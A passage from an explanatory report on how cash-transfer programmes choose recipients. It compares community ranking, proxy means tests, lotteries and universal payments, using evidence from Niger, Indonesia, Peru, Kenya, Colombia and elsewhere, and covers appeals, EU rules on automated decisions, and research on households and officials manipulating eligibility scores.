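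People may accept a list as fair if it is drawn by lottery. Schnitzer and colleagues compared how non-recipients in seven African programmes judged the selection process. In a Senegalese programme that used a community-based method common among aid agencies, only 38% thought the process was fair, compared with 90% in a programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo that used a lottery. The programmes differed in much more than their selection methods, so the gap does not measure the effect of a lottery, but the result shows that people can accept a method that does not try to find the neediest. Anyone can see how a lottery works, and losing one does not imply that a neighbour or an official thought somebody else was more deserving.

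### Formulas that people cannot check

People find it harder to accept a decision when they cannot tell what caused it. In Chad, residents did not understand why the formula had chosen some households and not others. One recipient said her neighbours attributed the selection to favouritism, although no villager had chosen anyone. Residents may therefore suspect favouritism even when a formula keeps local leaders from interfering.

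The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helped to finance. The programme ranked applicants using 57 indicators, including electricity use and car ownership. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, investigated it in 2023 and objected that such indicators can mislead. A poor family may use more electricity because its home is inefficient, for example, or keep an old car to fetch water.

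The formula as a whole can reasonably use indicators that have exceptions, because an indicator only has to be right on average, and without such indicators there would be nothing to predict with. But the family with the old car cannot argue that it is one of the exceptions if it doesn't know how much the car counted.

Disputes also arise when a government tries to correct a list. According to *Who gets help and why?* (McCarthy, 2026), Indonesian media reported in September 2025 that 45% of social assistance recipients may have been wrongly selected. The government began verifying 12 million recipients and removed 1.9 million from its main family grant as ineligible. Protests and complaints followed, many from people who said they were victims of system errors or false accusations.

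In an operation this large, some wrongful removals are almost certain. If 10 million of the 12 million recipients were eligible and the checks wrongly rejected only 2% of them, 200,000 eligible families would lose the grant. Losing a payment a family already depends on can do more damage than never getting one, so a programme has reason to demand stronger evidence before removing a household than before turning one down.

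### Satisfaction, trust and authority

People debating legitimacy often conflate satisfaction with the outcome, trust in the procedure, and a justified claim to authority. The Niger study gives good evidence on the first two. Among recipients, 99% were very satisfied, compared with 65% of non-recipients, a gap that mostly reflects who got the money. People were more willing to repeat a formula that seemed to make more mistakes, which suggests that they trusted the procedure.

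A programme has a justified claim to authority if people have good reason to accept its decisions even when they lose by them. Opinion surveys cannot establish this. If a village always ranks an unpopular minority last, most residents might be satisfied with the list and trust the meeting that produced it, but the minority would have no good reason to accept the result. Conversely, people may distrust an honest office because earlier officials stole.

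A lack of public objection is even weaker evidence that people accept a list than a survey is. At the public assemblies in Niger, residents approved 99% of the selected households. But in later private interviews, 78% of people in the community villages said that at least one poor household had been left out. Any method would have left some out, because there were so few places. Field staff also reported that villagers avoid disagreeing with a list in public.

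People disagree about what justifies a claim to authority. On one view, the best method is whichever gets the most help to those who need it, and participation is useful only when it improves the list. By that standard, the evidence from Niger favours the proxy means test, at least if need means low consumption. On another view, people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, even if their involvement makes the list slightly worse. Someone who holds this view could respond to the Niger evidence by reforming the committees, for instance by forbidding members to rank their own households.

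The case for a lottery also depends on how much poverty varies within a village. If everyone is about equally poor, a lottery treats equal claims equally, and a formula that separates households by tiny differences in predicted consumption has little advantage. But a lottery ignores the most important difference between families when some are starving and others are comfortable, even if people think it is fair.

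### Reasons, appeals and human review

An explanation is useful to an applicant if it tells her what kind of problem she has, because different problems need different remedies.

| Why a household may be left out | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong | An enumerator wrote down a tiled floor, but the floor is earth | Correct the record and recalculate the score |
| The record is right but the prediction is wrong | A widow with a good house has fallen ill and cannot work | Let a reviewer consider evidence outside the formula |
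| The household disagrees with the definition of poverty | The rule counts consumption and ignores future earnings | Change the rule through a public decision |
| The quota is full | The household is poor, but others scored lower | Find more money, or share it differently |

An applicant who receives only a score and a cut-off cannot tell why she was turned down. A better notice would list the traits on record, show which of them raised or lowered the score, and state whether the household was above the poverty line or just outside the quota. Publishing the exact weights would make the score even easier to check, but it would also show people which answers to change, so some governments keep the weights secret.

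Appeals catch mistakes that central staff miss, but only if people use them. A family that cannot read the notice or afford the bus fare to the district office may have the strongest case. Relying on appeals can therefore shift help towards people who are better at making them. A programme can reduce this problem by accepting appeals in the village and by rechecking a random sample of rejected households that did not appeal.

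Appeals also need funding. If a programme with 100 places fills them all at once, it can admit a household that wins its appeal only by removing another or by exceeding its budget. Holding back five places would avoid this, but five households would have to wait.

Human review adds little if the reviewer can only check the computer's arithmetic. To help the widow, the reviewer must be able to overrule the score. But that power brings back the risk of favouritism that made Nigeriens distrust their committees. Using reviewers from outside the village and requiring written reasons would limit the risk, though outsiders know less about the families. The Ethiopian experiment suggests that written criteria alone are not enough. Abay and colleagues found more favouritism among leaders who had to follow set criteria than among leaders who could choose their own, perhaps because leaders can claim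 to follow a rule that nobody checks while breaking it.

European law makes some of these safeguards compulsory. The EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, restricts decisions that computers make without meaningful human involvement, and requires safeguards such as a way to contest those decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and that the person must be able to understand how the system used her data to reach the result.

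The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for benefits, classing AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential assistance. Authorities must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee it. People seriously harmed by a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main reasons were. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act's ban on some forms of social scoring has applied since February 2025.

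The Act would not cover every poverty formula, even in Europe. Its definition of AI excludes a points system whose rules officials wrote entirely by hand. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple formula with weights estimated from survey data. But applicants need an explanation just as much in either case, because they cannot tell from a rejection letter how the authority set the weights.

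## Would it be better to pay everyone?

A government that pays everyone does not need a list of poor households, so it does not have to explain rejections or hear appeals. But it divides its budget among many more people. In the African simulations described earlier, a uniform payment reduced poverty less than a formula with the same budget. Hanna and Olken made a similar comparison for Indonesia and Peru and worked out how widely each country should spread its money.

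### Moving the cut-off in Indonesia and Peru

They used national household surveys from 2010–2011, covering 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. For each country they used the budget of a real cash programme, 1.83 billion dollars a year in Indonesia and 274 million in Peru. They counted the poorest 33% of households in Indonesia and 28% in Peru as poor. They then used a proxy means test to predict every household's consumption.

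Raising the cut-off leaves out fewer poor households but pays more non-poor ones. At a cut-off of zero, the programme pays nobody, so it leaves out all the poor and makes no inclusion errors. If the cut-off is high enough for everybody to qualify, the programme leaves out nobody but pays every non-poor household. Plotting the two errors for the cut-offs in between gives a curve that shows how much of one error a government must accept to reduce the other. To reach 80% of the poor, the programme had to pay between 22% and 31% of non-poor households. Reaching the rest meant paying far more non-poor households, because the formula scored the remaining poor households as well off.

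With a fixed budget, raising the cut-off also makes each payment smaller. Paying everyone saves the cost of the targeting survey, which is only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

Hanna and Olken weighed smaller payments against fewer exclusions using the same welfare function as the Bangladesh study. They also set σ = 3, so an extra dollar counts eight times as much for someone living on half as much. For each cut-off, they applied the function to what each household has per person after any transfer, then added up the results for all households.

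| At the cut-off with the highest welfare | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population paid | 19% | 18% |
| Exclusion rate | 58% | 52% |
| Inclusion errors as share of non-poor | 7% | 6% |
| Share of the money going to the poor | 74% | 74% |
| Same share under a universal payment | 33% | 28% |

The last two rows follow from the coverage and error rates. They imply that targeting gives the poor as a group about 2.2 times as much as a universal payment would in Indonesia, and about 2.7 times as much in Peru. Each selected household gets more than five times the universal amount.

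The best programme by this measure leaves out more than half of the poor. Much of this is due to the small quota. Even a perfect formula that paid 19% of Indonesians would miss about 42% of the poorest third. Larger payments to the households that look poorest add more to total welfare than small payments to everyone. Hanna and Olken reached similar conclusions with σ = 1 and σ = 5. They also found that targeting can do better than a universal payment even when it makes many mistakes. Indonesia's actual programme paid about 34% of non-poor households in 2008, which is well above the best programme's rate but far below the 100% that a universal payment would reach.

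### A budget of 60 dollars

A small example shows how the result depends on the formula. Three people live on 40 dollars a month and seven live on 100. The programme has 60 dollars to give. It can pay all ten people 6 dollars each, or use a formula to choose three people and pay them 20 dollars each. The table uses the same welfare function, with σ = 3.

| | Universal payment | Formula finds two of the three poor | Formula finds one of the three poor |
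|---|---|---|---|
| Money going to the poor | $18 | $40 | $20 |
| What the worst-off person has afterwards | $46 | $40 | $40 |
| Welfare gain (universal payment = 100) | 100 | 136 | 76 |

The weaker formula reaches one of the three poor people, barely more than the 0.9 that a lottery would reach on average. It still gives the poor slightly more money in total than the universal payment does, but all of that money goes to one person, so welfare rises by less.

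With σ = 1, the better formula's advantage over the universal payment shrinks from 36% to 20%. A ministry that cared only about the worst-off person would choose the universal payment over either formula.

### Equal treatment and the cost of becoming less poor

Targeting has two drawbacks that the welfare calculation leaves out. One is that it violates horizontal equity, the principle that a programme should treat people in the same circumstances alike. A formula does this whenever it pays only one of two equally poor families because their roofs differ.

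To measure horizontal equity, Hanna and Olken compared each household with those within five percentiles of it in the consumption ranking and calculated the share that received the same treatment. When the programme paid 30–40% of non-poor households, similar households received different treatment about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. A universal payment reduces this figure to zero, but so does a programme that pays nobody. Horizontal equity is therefore a reason to pay everyone only if the government also wants to help the poor. The measure also ignores how a programme treats people in different circumstances, so it doesn't reflect the fact that a universal payment gives a destitute family no more than a rich one.

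The other drawback of targeting is an implicit tax on becoming less poor. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a household with income *y* receives a benefit *b*. Its expected income is *y* + *p*(*y*) × *b*. Since *p* falls as income rises, the household can expect to lose part of any extra dollar it earns. The implicit tax rate is −*p*′(*y*) × *b*, where *p*′(*y*) is the change in probability per extra dollar.

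Suppose a family's income rises from 50 to 60 dollars a month, and its chance of receiving a 20-dollar benefit falls from 60% to 50%. Its expected benefit drops from 12 dollars to 10, which is an implicit tax of 20% on the extra 10 dollars of income.

A more accurate formula can make this tax steeper. If the formula were perfect, a family would lose the whole benefit as soon as its income crossed the line. Prediction errors spread that loss over a wider range of incomes. When Hanna and Olken doubled the prediction errors in a simulation, the implicit tax fell for the poor and rose slightly for the middle class.

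It isn't clear how much people respond to this tax. A review of seven randomised trials of government cash programmes found no systematic evidence that they reduced work. That is good evidence that receiving money doesn't make people idle, but weaker evidence on whether people avoid earning more for fear of losing a benefit.

A universal payment has no such phase-out, but taxes have to fund it. In a rich country, the income tax can take the payment back from people who don't need it. In Indonesia and Peru, most earners are below the income tax threshold, so a person at the 5th percentile and one at the 70th could keep the same amount. Taxes on spending recover some of the money, but they also fall on the poor. Raising more through income tax would require much higher rates for the few people who pay it.

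### What universal payments avoid

Nobody misses out on a universal payment because of a formula's mistake, and the four universal schemes that Kidd and Athias examined missed fewer than 10% of the people entitled to them. Universal schemes can still miss people for practical reasons. A government needs a list of all residents with no duplicates, and Hanna and Olken note that few developing countries have such a list. It also needs a way to pay people who have neither a bank account nor a postal address.

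Universal payments may also spare people the indignity of proving that they are poor. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, point out that queuing to apply takes time and that being identified as poor can be humiliating, which may discourage some of the neediest. Hanna and Olken's welfare calculation leaves out this psychological harm, so it probably overstates the benefit of targeting, though nobody knows by how much. The stigma research they cite comes mostly from the United States, where people usually have to apply, and stigma may be weaker where officials visit every home.

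When everyone qualifies, families have no reason to hide belongings and leaders cannot favour their relatives. A universal payment also avoids quarrels over who is on the list, which broke out in places such as Chad. And everyone knows what they are owed, so an official can't keep someone's money by claiming that she isn't eligible.

Evidence from Indonesia suggests that it matters whether people know what they are entitled to. In an experiment with subsidised rice, the government sent identification cards to eligible households in some villages and gave the list only to the village head in others. Households in the villages with cards received 26% more subsidised rice, and the amount that disappeared before reaching anyone fell by 33% to 58%. But the rice programme was targeted, so a government can make entitlements clear without paying everyone.

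Some programmes are open to everyone but ask for something that better-off people are less willing to give. India's rural employment scheme offers any rural resident up to 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage. People with better jobs seldom take it, but poor people have to do hard work to receive help. Hanna and Olken describe a less demanding version in Indonesia, where households had to apply in person before taking a proxy means test. Applying took about three hours, and recipients were about 20% poorer than those selected when officials visited every home. Better-off families seem to have stayed away because they expected to fail the test. But a complicated form could deter people who can't read.

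### Would voters pay for a larger programme?

All these comparisons assume that a universal programme and a targeted one have the same budget. Supporters of universal transfers reply that the budget depends on who benefits. If only the poor receive money, middle-class voters pay for a programme that gives them nothing, so they may vote to keep it small. If everyone receives money, more voters may accept the taxes that fund it, and the poor could get more even though they receive a smaller fraction of the total.

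Stephen Kidd, who wrote *Hit and Miss* with Athias, has long defended universal benefits on these grounds. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, also supports universal social protection. Its 2012 recommendation on social protection floors names universality as a principle. But it allows countries to combine universal benefits with social insurance and assistance for the poor, so it doesn't commit governments to giving everyone the same payment.

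There is good evidence that formulas exclude many poor people and that existing universal schemes miss few of the people entitled to them. It is plausible, but less certain, that people support programmes that pay them. It is a political conjecture that this support would increase the budget enough to leave the poor better off.

By Hanna and Olken's figures, a universal programme would need about 2.2 times the budget in Indonesia and 2.7 times in Peru to give the poor as a group as much as the best targeted programme does. Matching the gain in total welfare may take less. In the ten-person example, the poor also receive about 2.2 times as much under the better formula as under a universal programme with the same budget, but the universal programme would match the formula's welfare gain with 88 dollars, 47% more than the targeted budget. It needs less than 2.2 times the budget because it also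 reaches the poor person whom the formula misses and adds a little to everyone else's welfare. Neither calculation subtracts the cost of the extra taxes.

Sceptics reply that budgets rarely grow that much. J-PAL's *Preparing for shocks through Universal Basic Income* warns that universal schemes are likely to cost more and could draw attention away from the poorest. Tax revenue also tends to grow slowly. In a sample of 18 countries cited in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, tax revenue took the entire twentieth century to rise from 8% to 25% of national income.

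This history shows that a large increase would be unusual, but it doesn't show how voters respond when a targeted benefit becomes universal. The sceptics' reply is partly conjecture too. Testing it would require comparing the budgets of otherwise similar governments that did and didn't make the change. But for an aid agency spending a fixed grant, voters' support makes little difference, so the fixed-budget comparison is the right one.

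### Places where everyone was paid

GiveDirectly is now making universal payments in Malawi. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) reports that the 198-million-dollar programme is paying up to 230,000 adults in two districts about 700 dollars each, roughly a year's economic output per person. Residents of the village of Kamala have bought sewing machines, goats and iron roofing, and opened a food stall and a small cinema. These are anecdotes published by a network that promotes basic income, and without comparison villages they cannot show how much difference the money made.

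Knight also reports an estimate that each dollar distributed generates about $2.50 of local economic activity. GiveDirectly attributes that figure to its earlier programme in Siaya, Kenya. Banerjee and colleagues describe the Kenyan transfers behind this research as more narrowly targeted than a basic income, so the estimate is evidence for giving cash but not for giving it to everyone.

The most ambitious trial of universal cash is also in Kenya. J-PAL lists a sample of 14,474 households in 295 villages. GiveDirectly paid every adult in some of these villages, and the researchers compared the paid villages with villages that received nothing. They randomly assigned each paid village to one of three schedules: monthly payments for twelve years, the same monthly payments for two years, or a lump sum equal to the two-year total. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

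The latest full results, in the 2023 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, come from surveys taken between October 2019 and January 2020, when all three groups had received about the same amount. In the villages with twelve-year payments, businesses' revenue after costs was about 50% higher than in unpaid villages, and there were 25% more businesses outside farming. People did not work less overall, but they did less paid farm work and spent more time running their own businesses. Household consumption rose by about 5%, nearly all of it food, and depression fell substantially. There was no clear change in consumer prices, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

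Lump sums helped businesses at least as much as the twelve-year payments did, but improved mental health less. The two-year payments helped businesses noticeably less than the lump sums did. Since people in the twelve-year group had so far received no more money than those in the two-year group, their stronger results probably came partly from knowing that more would follow.

J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports that the pandemic wiped out the extra income from the new businesses. GiveDirectly's more recent *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that Kenyan recipients were spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later, but they had received lump sums in Siaya through a different programme.

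In Uganda, the charity Raising the Village gave every household in its villages not cash but farm inputs, training and help with saving. *We're All in This Together* (Mahmud and Riley, 2026) reports a trial in which 335 villages, in 114 clusters, were randomly assigned to receive the programme or nothing. Almost three years after the programme began, households in the programme villages consumed 10% more than those in the other villages and had 31% more wealth, not counting land. Poor and better-off households both gained. The poorest quarter of households in the programme villages earned about as much as the second-richest quarter in the other villages.

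The programme cost only 339 dollars per household, adjusted for local prices, partly because it taught villagers in groups. A trainer can add one more person to a class at little cost, while a cash programme with a fixed budget can add a recipient only by paying the others less. The results are therefore of little use in deciding how widely to spread a cash budget.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some places to a universal payment and others to a targeted payment with the same total budget. The trials in Kenya and Uganda both compare a universal programme with no programme. Mahmud and Riley reviewed 54 studies of cash and livelihood programmes and found that only three of the programmes were universal. Pilots in rich countries do not provide this comparison either. USBIG, a basic income network, notes that more than half of 105 local guaranteed-income programmes in the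 United States restricted payments to people on low incomes.

A trial could compare targeting with paying everyone by giving villages equal budgets and measuring consumption, conflict and satisfaction among all residents, paid or not. It could not test the political argument, because voters in a few hundred villages do not set the national budget.

### The cost of not knowing who is poor

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* sets a target poverty rate and calculates the cheapest way to reach it, rather than starting with a fixed budget. The study uses household surveys from 34 countries home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, meaning those living on less than 2.15 dollars a day at 2017 international prices. The target is an extreme poverty rate of 1% in each country, down from 13% across the whole sample.

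A government with perfect information would give each poor household exactly what it lacks. With less information, it must also pay households that might not be poor if it wants to reach every household that is. Suppose two households in ten are each a dollar short. If the government can't tell which two, it needs ten dollars instead of two. If it can safely rule out four of the ten, it needs six.

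| What the government knows | What it pays | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every household's consumption | Exactly what each poor household lacks | $52 billion |
| Household traits, such as assets and schooling | Amounts that vary with those traits | $211 billion |
| Household traits | One amount for every selected household in a country | $293 billion |
| Region, and whether the area is urban or rural | Amounts that vary by area | $306 billion |
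| Country only | The same top-up for everyone in a country | $370 billion |
| Country only | The full 2.15 dollars a day for everyone | $1,110 billion |

The figures in the last four rows follow from percentages in the study. Knowing household traits saves about 160 billion dollars a year compared with giving everyone the same top-up, and perfect information would save roughly 160 billion more. Knowing only where people live achieves about 40% of the first saving and requires no home visits. The top-up costs a third as much as paying everyone the full 2.15 dollars because even very poor people already consume something.

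Collecting the information costs little compared with what it saves. In Togo, a household questionnaire would add 16 million dollars to the cost of a programme based on satellite images, but save 272 million in transfers.

These figures assume that the surveys are up to date and that the payments don't change what people earn. The cheapest feasible plan would still cost 16% of national income in the average country, more than most governments could raise alone. The payments would also have to be much larger than usual. Typical payments add about a fifth to a poor household's consumption, which would leave most poor recipients below the line, so no budget could come close to the goal with payments of that size.

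The advantage of targeting also varies between countries. It is very large where few people are poor, but in some of the poorest countries a uniform top-up costs little more than the best targeted plan, because most households need the money. Banerjee and colleagues say such countries face "a rather cruel dilemma" because they lack both the data to target well and the money to pay everyone.

The best choice also depends on how ambitious the programme is. With the modest budgets Hanna and Olken studied, a government does the most good by paying fewer than one household in five. The cheapest way to bring extreme poverty in Togo down to 1% is to pay every household except those reliably above the poverty line. Eliminating extreme poverty would in effect require a universal basic income, because some poor households look well off on every trait the survey records.

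## How do people game a targeting rule, and what does it cost to stop them?

A programme that pays only households with low scores gives people a reason to hide a television, which a universal payment does not. It also gives local politicians something to offer their supporters.

People can respond to a targeting rule in four ways. A household can misreport, for example by hiding its motorcycle under a tarpaulin before the enumerator arrives. It can actually change what it owns or does, as in 18th- and 19th-century Britain, where people boarded up windows to avoid a tax on them. An official can alter the records after the interview. Where neighbours choose the recipients, they can rank strategically, as committee members in Niger did when they put themselves on the list.

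These responses do different kinds of harm and need different remedies. A family that lies about owning a television still has it, but selling a cow to qualify means losing the milk. Keeping the formula secret may leave a household unsure which lie would help, but it doesn't protect against an official who has a copy.

### Colombia's scores after officials got the formula

Colombia began using a proxy means test called Sisbén in the 1990s. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined its records for about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003. The formula turned answers about utilities, housing, education and family into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other programmes. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software,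 but municipalities decided when to interview people and processed the answers.

In the early years, many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover consider this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had scores just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, and the gap grew until 2003.

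Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. The scores from the questionnaire's about 16 billion possible combinations of answers don't pile up below 47. They also found no jump at 47 when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score. Municipalities had not started to interview more people in poor neighbourhoods either.

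The researchers then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so whoever was cheating had usually changed the answers rather than the final score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same survey supervisor. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers to others in their municipality. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

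The cheating was also linked to elections. In the six months before an election, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer, by 0.18 standard deviations for a winning margin 18 percentage points narrower. A close race did not predict a larger jump in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. This fits the idea that politicians lowered scores to win votes. The jump was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, but these places may also differ in many other ways.

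Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million, and that this cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. The timing alone can't prove that releasing the formula caused the cheating. But without the formula, an official would need a lot of trial and error to find answers that produce a score just under 47.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the new version too. In Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) also attribute bunching at a benefit threshold to households rather than officials.

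### A television question in Indonesia

Bunching shows that somebody manipulated the scores, but not whether households gave up anything they owned. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested this by adding questions to Indonesia's 2015 targeting census, which covered 25 million households. Enumerators asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television in some of the 34 provinces, chosen at random, and asked about the number of rooms in the rest. A second random draw determined whether they asked about active SIM cards or a modern toilet.

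Households had good reason to think their answers would count. The government had held meetings in every village to explain that the census would determine who received benefits, and it usually repeated most questions in the next census. The final formula ignored the new questions, but only a small group of officials knew that.

To measure the effect on reported ownership, the researchers used a separate national survey, unconnected with benefits, of about 290,000 households. For actual purchases, they used television sales from a market research firm whose data covered 85–90% of the market, and phone companies' records of active SIM cards.

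About six months after the census, households in provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. Since 11% of households reported owning one, this was a drop of about 15%. But sales had not fallen. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to explain the drop in reported ownership, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 4%. They conclude that at least 96% of the drop came from false reporting. The drop in reported ownership had disappeared a year later.

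The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that televisions are easier to hide than rooms or toilets, and that people saw them as a clearer sign of wealth. That view fits the researchers' estimate that hiding a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points if the formula had counted it, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other traits.

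This is strong evidence that a complicated, secret formula did not stop people buying televisions. The evidence on SIM cards is less precise, and the experiment did not cover assets that earn money, such as livestock. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen under a simple rule that everyone understands, such as the one GiveDirectly once used, which selected households by whether they had a thatched roof. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule may distort behaviour more.

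The false reports are also a problem because they appeared in the kind of survey that governments use to calculate poverty rates and statisticians use to fit formulas. If people lie in these surveys, the next formula will be fitted to false data.

### Why traits that are cheap to change should count for less

Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombian families who moved or hid their belongings, and even borrowed and lent children. The children make a convenient example. Suppose a programme pays a household *β* dollars more for each member. Borrowing one niece for the day of the interview is easy, but each further child is harder to arrange, so borrowing *d* children costs the family ½*cd*², where *c* measures how hard borrowing is for that family. The family chooses *d* to maximise

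*βd* − ½*cd*².

It stops when one more child would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at *d* = *β*/*c*.

Let *β* be 4 dollars. A family with many relatives nearby has *c* = 1, so it borrows four children and gains 16 dollars. A family with fewer relatives has *c* = 2, so it borrows two and gains 8. The families are equally poor and have the same number of children of their own, yet the first now receives 8 dollars more.

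If the designer halves *β* to 2 dollars, one family borrows two children and gains 4 dollars, and the other borrows one child and gains 2 dollars. The unfair difference drops from 8 dollars to 2, a quarter of what it was, because the gain from cheating is *β*²/*c*. The gain is also larger when *c* is low, so a trait that is cheap to change should get less weight than an equally informative one that is expensive to change.

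If *c* were the same for everyone, all families would gain the same amount and their order would not change. So accuracy suffers because some people can manipulate a trait more easily than others. Even when the order stays the same, people waste effort borrowing children. A ministry concerned with their welfare should count that waste, but a lender interested only in profit may ignore it.

Reducing a weight has a cost too, because family size does say something about poverty. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) choose the weights that give the smallest errors after people have responded to them. With one trait, they minimise the average of

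(*y_i* − *β*₀ − *β* × (*x_i* + *β*/*c_i*))²,

where *y_i* is the payment that household *i* should get, *β*₀ is a constant, *x_i* is the household's trait before the rule existed, and *β*/*c_i* is how far the household changes it. Ordinary least squares leaves out the last term, as if nobody would respond.

Companies that use scoring formulas usually keep them secret and refit them from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case designed to show how badly this approach can fail. A standard formula's average squared error rose from 0.27 to almost 4,000 once people responded to it. Refitting the formula on the manipulated data helped, but it took around a thousand rounds to come close to the 1.94 error of their new method, which anticipates manipulation. When nobody manipulated anything, however, the new method's error was 9.2, far worse than the standard formula's 0.27.

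### Paying Kenyans to fool a formula

To use this method, a designer has to know how hard each trait is to change. Björkegren and colleagues measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks the researchers paid people to change one habit, for example 3 shillings for each text message they sent. A given payment changed the number of outgoing texts about 17 times as much as the number of outgoing calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, because they depend on other people. Some participants also changed their habits much more easily than others, with those at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

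In other weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. Other offers rewarded people for looking intelligent or for being active phone users. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard formula or a manipulation-proof one, and either kept the formula secret or showed its weights and a calculator. Each formula used only three traits. For income, the manipulation-proof version reduced the weight on outgoing calls by 13% and on outgoing texts by 73%.

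The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over the three targets.

| Formula | Kept secret | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Manipulation-proof | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard formula with a published manipulation-proof one raised the error by only 8%, which is the researchers' estimate of how much error transparency adds. They treat it as an upper limit because a secret formula can leak. But the manipulation-proof formula had slightly less error than the standard one when both were secret, and publishing it raised its error by 13% from that lower level.

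These percentages are a weak guide for a cash programme. The formulas predicted phone activity well, but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence scores. The typical error was larger than the average payment of about 3 dollars. Each figure in the table comes from fewer than 260 weekly observations. A real proxy means test also uses dozens of traits, and many of them, such as having brick walls, are much harder to change than a texting habit. The experiment does show that ordinary phone users can exploit a formula once they see it. When the formula was secret, participants often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. The experiment also shows that a designer can limit the damage without hiding the formula.

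The method gives less weight to traits that are easy to fake, so a family whose poverty shows mainly in those traits may lose its place because others might fake them.

### Making people apply

A programme can make people apply in person instead of making traits harder to fake, as in the Indonesian scheme that Hanna and Olken describe. In *Self-Targeting* (2013), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested this in 400 villages when the government expanded its main family grant in 2011. The grant was worth about 130 dollars a year for six years and was meant for roughly the poorest 5% of the population. In half of the villages, officials listed possible recipients from earlier surveys and local leaders' suggestions, visited them, and enrolled those who passed a proxy means test. In the other half, households had to apply before taking the same test, and they lost about half a day's work travelling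 a few kilometres and queuing.

In villages where households had to apply for the grant, recipients were about a fifth poorer than in villages where officials visited households, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive it. One reason is that officials had failed to visit many poor households. Another is that, among households with similar belongings, those with lower consumption were more likely to apply, a difference that the formula missed. The researchers estimate that recipients would still have been poorer in the application villages even if officials had interviewed every household in the other villages.

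Much of the improvement seems to have come from people's expectations about the test. A household with a 40% chance of passing could expect $312 over six years, while one with a 1% chance could expect less than $8. A small cost is enough to discourage the second household but not the first. The test is therefore essential to the design, even though it makes many mistakes.

Making the application harder did not make targeting any more accurate. The researchers moved some registration sites farther away and, in some villages, required both spouses to attend. The longer distance reduced applications from rich and poor about equally, so people travelled farther with no gain in accuracy.

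Self-targeting also had lower administrative costs than the proxy means test, according to Alatas and colleagues. Part of the saving comes from having applicants travel instead of enumerators. Applicants who fail the test lose half a day's work for nothing. About 40% of the poorest households did not apply, perhaps because they hadn't heard about the programme, could not leave work or felt ashamed. A programme could also visit such households at home, but it would first have to find them.

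### Paying neighbours to rank honestly

Neighbours who know each other well may still lie when money depends on their answers. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, measured how much they lie. They put 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, into groups of about five neighbours and asked them to rank one another by income, assets and profits. They told half of the groups that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that top-ranked people would get extra tickets in a lottery for $100 grants.

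When grants were at stake, the correlation between the rankings and the survey data was 30–34% lower. People favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends, but not local leaders. A programme that protects its list only from powerful people would miss this favouritism. People in this study had an incentive to make their friends look successful, and in a poverty programme they would be similarly tempted to make their friends look poor. People also face this temptation when a survey asks them what a rule should value and they know that the answer may affect their own chances.

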